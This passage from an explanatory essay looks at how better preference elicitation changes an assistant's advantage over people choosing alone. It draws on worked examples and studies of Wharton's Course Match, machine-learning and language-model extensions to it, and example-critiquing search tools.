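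Suppose living ten minutes closer to work is worth £150 a month to a tenant, who is choosing between two flats. One is ten minutes closer but has a higher rent, and the difference is equally likely to be anything from £50 to £250 a month. Left alone, the tenant thinks too little about the journey and acts as if the ten minutes were worth only £90. They choose wrongly whenever the extra rent is between £90 and £150, which happens 30% of the time and costs them £30 a month on average, so their average regret is £9 a month. An assistant that estimates the value at £110 is wrong 20% of the time, at an average cost of £20 a month, so its average regret is £4 a month.

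| | Tenant acts on | Assistant acts on | Tenant's regret | Assistant's regret | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough questions | £90 | £110 | £9 | £4 | £5 |
| Better questions | £90 | £130 | £9 | £1 | £8 |
| Many more questions | £90 | £140 | £9 | £0.25 | £8.75 |
| Better questions that also help the tenant think | £120 | £130 | £2.25 | £1 | £1.25 |

Better questions widen the advantage from £5 to £8. Asking many more questions then adds only 75p, because the advantage is already close to its limit of £9. Each time the assistant halves its error, it makes half as many wrong choices and each one costs half as much, so its regret falls by three quarters, leaving much less for later improvements to remove.

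In the last row, the advantage shrinks to £1.25, but the tenant is no worse off. If they use the assistant, they still lose only £1 a month, and if they choose alone, they lose £2.25 instead of £9.

### Where students' reports go wrong

The most detailed evidence on the value of better elicitation comes from universities that ration seats in popular courses. The Wharton School, a business school in Pennsylvania, has used a system called Course Match since 2013. Students give each course up to 100 points, and can add or subtract points for taking two particular courses together. Everyone gets nearly the same budget of play money. The software looks for prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats, then buys each student the highest-scoring schedule within their budget. Because the software makes the choice, mistakes in the points can lead to a worse schedule.

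Before Wharton adopted the system, Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested it on 132 of the school's MBA students. The students had ten minutes to assign points to 25 real courses, then answered up to 19 questions about which of two complete schedules they preferred. The points contradicted 15.6% of these comparisons, and 7.9% of those in which the student strongly preferred one schedule. Three quarters of the students contradicted themselves at least once, though large contradictions were rare.

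Students had most trouble reporting how much they liked each course. Suppose a student ranks ten courses. A schedule with their 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 9th choices beats one with their 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th, whatever the exact points. This comparison needs only ordinal information, which is the order of the courses. But to compare a schedule of the 1st, 2nd, 8th, 9th and 10th choices with one of the 3rd to 7th, the software needs cardinal information, which is how much better the top two are than the rest. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more likely when ranking the schedules depended on cardinal information. Such schedules also tend to be closer in value, which makes them harder to rank, but the difference was still 15 percentage points after Budish and Kessler allowed for the gap in reported points.

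The form also had no way to record that some students want classes spread evenly from Monday to Thursday or want to avoid long gaps in a day. Few students used the adjustments for pairs of courses, and the median student used none.

These mistakes reduced the system's lead over the auction Wharton then used, in which students bid for courses themselves. When students compared their schedules from the two systems, 56 preferred the new system's and 42 the auction's. The points they had reported implied a split of 79 to 35 in favor of the new system. Budish and Kessler treat the second result as an upper limit on what accurate reporting could achieve. If a student accidentally gives a course too many points, the software is more likely to buy it, and the inflated points then overstate how much the student values the schedule.

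This is some evidence that better elicitation would widen an assistant's lead over people acting for themselves. But the new system and the auction also divide the seats differently, so the lead doesn't come from elicitation alone.

### Correcting the reports with comparisons

Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, designed an extension called Machine Learning-powered Course Match, which uses comparisons between schedules to correct the points. It works as follows:

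1. The student fills in the usual form.
2. The software trains a neural network on the student's points, so that it can predict the value of any schedule to that student.
3. It estimates course prices to find out which schedules the student can probably afford.
4. Among the affordable schedules the student hasn't yet compared, it picks the one with the highest predicted value.
5. It asks the student to compare this schedule with others they have already ranked, until it knows where the new one belongs.
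6. It retrains the network on the answers and returns to step 4, until the student decides to stop.
7. It allocates the courses using everyone's final network.

In step 5, the software first asks the student to compare a new schedule with one in the middle of their ranked list, and each answer rules out half of the remaining places for it. This lets the software infer many comparisons it never asked about. With 25 questions it can rank at least ten schedules, which shows which schedule the student prefers in each of the 45 pairs.

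In an example from Soumalias and colleagues, a student can take two of four courses but can't afford courses 1 and 2 together. They replace the neural network with a weighted sum to keep the example simple.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Pair the software would buy | True value of that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's true values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
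| Points on the form | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
| After one comparison | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
| After two comparisons | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

The software first asks the student to choose between courses 1 and 4 and courses 2 and 4, the two affordable pairs with the most points. The student prefers 1 and 4, so the software raises its estimate for course 1 and lowers it for course 2. The student then prefers 1 and 3 to 1 and 4, which corrects the order of courses 3 and 4. Two more comparisons change nothing. The estimates are still wrong by up to five points, but the software already buys the best pair.

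### What ten comparisons are worth

To test the method, Soumalias and colleagues simulated 100 students who each wanted up to five of 25 courses. They gave each student true preferences, then added mistakes to the reported preferences until the simulated students used the form and contradicted themselves about as much as students at Wharton had. Ten comparisons per student raised average utility by 7–11% and the worst-off student's utility by 17–29%, depending on how scarce seats were and how much students' preferences overlapped.

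The table shows one of the more realistic settings, with 25% more seats than students wanted. On this scale, 100 is the average utility when the software is given everyone's full preferences.

| Comparisons per student | Average utility | Worst-off student's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Course Match) | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 80.1 | 42.6 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 49.0 |
| 10 | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| 15 | 89.2 | 53.9 |
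| 20 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| 0, but with no mistakes on the form | 98.8 | 72.7 |

The first five comparisons added 5.9 points to the average, and the last five added 1.0. Even after twenty comparisons, the software had recovered only a little over half of the loss caused by the students' mistakes. It improves more slowly than the assistant in the flat example because it has to learn the values of 25 courses and how they combine, while that assistant has to learn only one weight.

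Ten comparisons chosen by the method added 8.3 points, while ten between random affordable schedules added only 0.6. Random questions worked almost as well as chosen ones for Pep because it had learned from other users' profiles. But here, each student's network learns only from that student, and most random pairs contain schedules the student would never choose.

Better elicitation also raised scores more than a better method of allocating seats did. When simulated students took turns, using the same mistaken reports, they averaged 76.5. Switching from taking turns to Course Match added 2.8 points, about a third of what the ten comparisons added.

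Not every student benefits from answering comparisons. When only one student answered ten comparisons, that student preferred the resulting schedule 78.5% of the time and the schedule from the form alone 10.4% of the time. With twenty comparisons, the figures were 85.2% and 8.0%.

### Would real students gain as much?

The simulated students never made a mistake when comparing two schedules, but real students probably do. Budish and Kessler asked the same comparison first and last, swapping the schedules' positions on the screen the second time. Of the 115 students who saw it, 17 (15%) changed their answer. If these changes were independent mistakes, each answer had about an 8% chance of being wrong. But some of the students may have liked the two schedules equally, which they had no way to say.

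If the other comparisons were as unreliable, many of the contradictions came from errors in the comparisons rather than in the form, and the form misranked about 9% of pairs, not 16%. The simulated students' forms misranked 19% in the setting shown in the table, so the method may have had about twice as many mistakes to correct in the simulation as it would with real students.

The gain depends on how inaccurately students report their preferences. When Soumalias and colleagues increased all the sources of error by half, ten comparisons raised average utility by 24% instead of about 10%. When they halved the errors, the method still helped, but less. This is expected, since there is less regret to remove when the original choice is better.

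The gain could be smaller for students choosing real courses, who may fill in the form more carefully than the Wharton students did, with little training and nothing at stake. But it could also be larger, because a real student at Wharton chooses from more than 300 courses a term, which leaves more room for oversights. Soumalias and colleagues propose trying the method at a university that already uses Course Match and asking students which of the two resulting schedules they prefer.

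### Letting a language model answer the comparisons

Answering dozens of comparisons is tedious. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could answer them for the student, using the same simulated university. The student writes one description of what they want, and the model uses it to answer about 300 comparisons. The software then uses these answers to correct the student's form.

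This raised the value of students' schedules by 19–22%, depending on which language models were used. In the main test, the gain was 19.3% and 74% of students got a better schedule. In the same simulation, having students answer twenty comparisons themselves, without mistakes, raised the value by 14.2%. The language model's answers were right only 72–75% of the time, but there were many more of them.

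The students in this experiment, their preferences and the mistakes on their forms were all artificial. A language model wrote the descriptions from each student's underlying preferences, with instructions not to mention exact numbers. Courses had unlimited seats, so every student got the schedule the software predicted they would like best. The experiment therefore tests how well the software learns preferences, but not what happens when students compete for seats.

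The large gain is probably due partly to how the descriptions were written. The simulated students forgot courses and misjudged points on the form, but a model wrote their descriptions from their actual preferences. Real students would be just as confused when describing their preferences as when filling in the form. In the lottery experiment, people's own prompts also conveyed less than the ones Claude wrote from their choices.

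Soumalias and colleagues also replaced the language model with a program that gave wrong answers at random, at a rate they set.

| Correct answers | Change in the value of the schedule | Students with a better schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% | 84.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% | 71.9% |
| 60% | +4.3% | 52.9% |
| 55% | −14.2% | 26.1% |

Their theory implies that the true preferences still fit the answers best as long as more than half of the answers are correct. In practice, when 55% were correct, students would have been better off if the software had used only their forms. The researchers had tuned the software for answers more accurate than these and didn't retune it for this test, so it probably gave these answers too much weight.

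A real language model with 72% accuracy also gained less than the artificial one did at 70%. The difference may be partly chance, but a model that misreads a description is likely to repeat the mistake in every comparison that includes that description, and such mistakes don't cancel out as random ones do.

As with Machine Learning-powered Course Match, students who report their preferences accurately have less to gain. When Soumalias and colleagues halved the sources of error on the form, the gain fell from 19.3% to 3.9%, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. If real students' forms are about as accurate as the repeated question suggests, their gain could be closer to 3.9%, though their individual mistakes may be more serious than those in the test.

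The language models are now old, and in a short trial, OpenAI's o1 got more than 80% of the comparisons right. Newer models should interpret a student's description better still, but they can't recover a preference that it neither states nor suggests.

### Fast gains, then slow ones

Other ways of learning preferences show a similar pattern. Ellis and Huang found that as few as two lottery choices predicted a person's later choices as well as their written prompt did, and the other eleven lottery choices added little. Most of the benefit from GATE's questions also came in the first few minutes.

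Both studies scored the assistant against people's own answers. In the course simulations, the researchers knew every student's true preferences, so they could calculate regret.

A curve can level off even when there is more to learn. In the flat example, progress slows because the assistant already makes almost the best choice. The digital twins, however, gained little from hundreds of extra answers because they used the data poorly, so a better way of using it would have helped more than additional questions.

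Assistants can also have a lot of room to improve when people haven't yet formed their preferences, as the agents' low scores in CoShop showed. An assistant that asks the wrong kind of question may stop improving long before it reaches the limit set by the person's own regret.

People who choose erratically have more to gain from an assistant, but the assistant needs longer to learn their preferences. In a short conversation, better questions may therefore widen the assistant's advantage most for people who are only moderately inconsistent.

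### Do the questions help people choose alone?

All the gains in the course simulations come from the software's lower regret. The simulated students can't learn from the questions, so the simulations can't show whether real students would also choose better on their own after answering them. No experiment seems to have varied the quality of elicitation and measured how well the same people choose unaided.

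Two studies come close to answering this question. One, *Should recommendation agents think like people?* (Bloom, Lurie and colleagues, 2006), examined whether shoppers choose better when a recommendation program weights product features much as they do. Shoppers chose better when either the program's weights or its way of deciding resembled their own. When both were dissimilar, they sometimes did no better than with a randomly ordered list, and sometimes worse.

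A random list is close to no help, so this is fairly direct evidence that the advantage grows as the assistant understands the person better, and that an assistant that understands them poorly enough can leave them choosing worse than they would unaided. But the study compared programs with more or less suitable weights, not different ways of asking for those weights, so it doesn't show whether good questions would also have improved the shoppers' unaided choices.

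The other study, *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011), compared two versions of an example-critiquing tool for students looking for somewhere to live. Students refined their preferences by reacting to the flats the tool showed. The basic version showed the six best matches. The other showed three matches and three suggestions, flats that could become the best match if the student had a preference they hadn't yet mentioned. For example, a studio five minutes from the university might prompt a student to say they care about distance.

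Forty students used both versions, then looked through all 100 flats and picked their favourite. The table shows how often they had already found that flat.

| Order | With the first version | With the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version, then suggestions | 45% | 80% |
| Suggestions, then basic version | 72% | 67% |

Students did better with suggestions and stated more preferences (5.8 on average, compared with 4.8 without them). Among students who missed their favourite flat the first time, 83% of those who stated more preferences on the second attempt found it, compared with 45% of those who didn't.

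The basic version also did better when students had already used the suggestions, at 67% instead of 45%. The researchers attribute this to students remembering the preferences they had discovered and stating them more accurately afterwards. If so, good elicitation made them better at searching with a weaker tool, which could narrow an assistant's advantage.

However, with about 20 students in each group, the difference between 45% and 67% could be due to chance. In the second search, students also had to name a new flat only if they thought it was better, so some may have succeeded by remembering a good flat rather than by better understanding what they wanted. The basic version was also an aid, so the experiment can't show how well students would have chosen from the list of flats alone.
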